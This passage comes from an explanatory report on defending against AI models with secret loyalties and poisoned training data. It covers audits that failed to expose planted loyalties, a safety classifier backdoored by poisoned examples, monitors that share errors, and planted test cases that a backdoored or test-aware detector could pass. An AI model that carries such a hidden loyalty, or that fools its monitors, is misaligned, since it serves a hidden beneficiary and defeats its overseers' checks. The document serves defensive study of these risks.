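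Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about never exposed the loyalty, even when they knew the conditions under which it appeared. When they knew the politician, their best method exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts. Petri, the automated auditor, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones either. The tests were small, with 30 attempts per method and model, and did not include methods that read a model's internals.

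Checking the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the model gave its highest rating to seven conversations, five of them poisoned. At about 3%, it gave that rating to three, one of them poisoned. One correct flag may be enough to start an investigation. But the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme actions, so they were much easier to recognise than a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

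The result also depends on the detector not being corrupted itself. The research agenda cites an experiment in which a few dozen poisoned examples gave a safety classifier a backdoor that standard testing could miss. It recommends that defenders get monitors from a different source than the systems they monitor, and that governments buy AI from several suppliers.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that defenders have one advantage because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary. An auditor can describe the same situation several times, change only who would benefit, and look for a difference in the model's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger found that this comparison could confirm a suspected loyalty, but only when the auditor already knew both the beneficiary and the conditions that trigger it. Testing every combination would take too much computation.

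### Testing the detector

Using a detector of a different lineage is the most direct way to reduce shared faults. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, but one of them could still be useful alongside a leading model. Suppose a leading model is wrong 8% of the time and a small one 34%, about the averages in the study. At that correlation, both would be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with about 4.8% for two leading models that are each wrong 8% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56.

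The small model would raise many more false alarms, so this combination makes sense only where a mistaken flag does little harm. If the models vote instead, giving weak judges an equal vote can cancel the benefit of their independence. A mixed group of eleven models had about twice as many effective votes as the six leading models alone, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together.

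Lineage matters most when someone has deliberately corrupted the detector. An attacker inside one company would have trouble planting the same loyalty in another company's model, so an outside detector could serve the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler. An outside detector is less useful against a falsehood that is widespread on the web, because both companies have probably trained their models on it.

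Developers can measure shared errors by planting documents or answers with known faults among the material a detector normally checks. If the detector catches all 300 planted faults of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of faults of that kind. If two detectors each miss 20% of faults, the developer can plant 1,000 faults to test whether their misses are independent. About 40 faults would get past both detectors if the misses are independent, and about 120 if their correlation is 0.5.

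The developer should look at both the average correlation and which faults the detectors miss. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes. On eight fact-checking datasets, with 100 labelled examples each, this method selected simple majority voting every time. A trusted set may therefore be more useful for discovering shared errors than for working around them.

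Planted cases can only test whether a detector catches the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. A detector with a backdoor could catch all of them and still approve the documents its attacker wants to get through. The cases also have to look like ordinary material, since models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Developers should keep the cases out of future training data and replace them regularly, because a later detector may otherwise have memorised the answers.

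Human review of a random sample can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. The sample must include material the detectors passed, because reviewing only what they flagged can't reveal what they all missed. If 1% of a chatbot's approved answers are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one false answer. Random review is nearly useless for finding rare poison. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them.

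People also share errors, though less than the models did in Kohli's study. The nine models had between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes on three sets of questions, while human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 by the same calculation. Peer reviewers passed the bixonimania article, a reminder that reviewers need time and evidence to recognise a falsehood. For medical claims, they need to check the original sources instead of judging whether an answer sounds right.

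A detector can replace only some of the human checking. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human-checked answers needed to measure that model's performance. A developer who would otherwise need people to check 2,000 answers would still need them to check at least 1,000.
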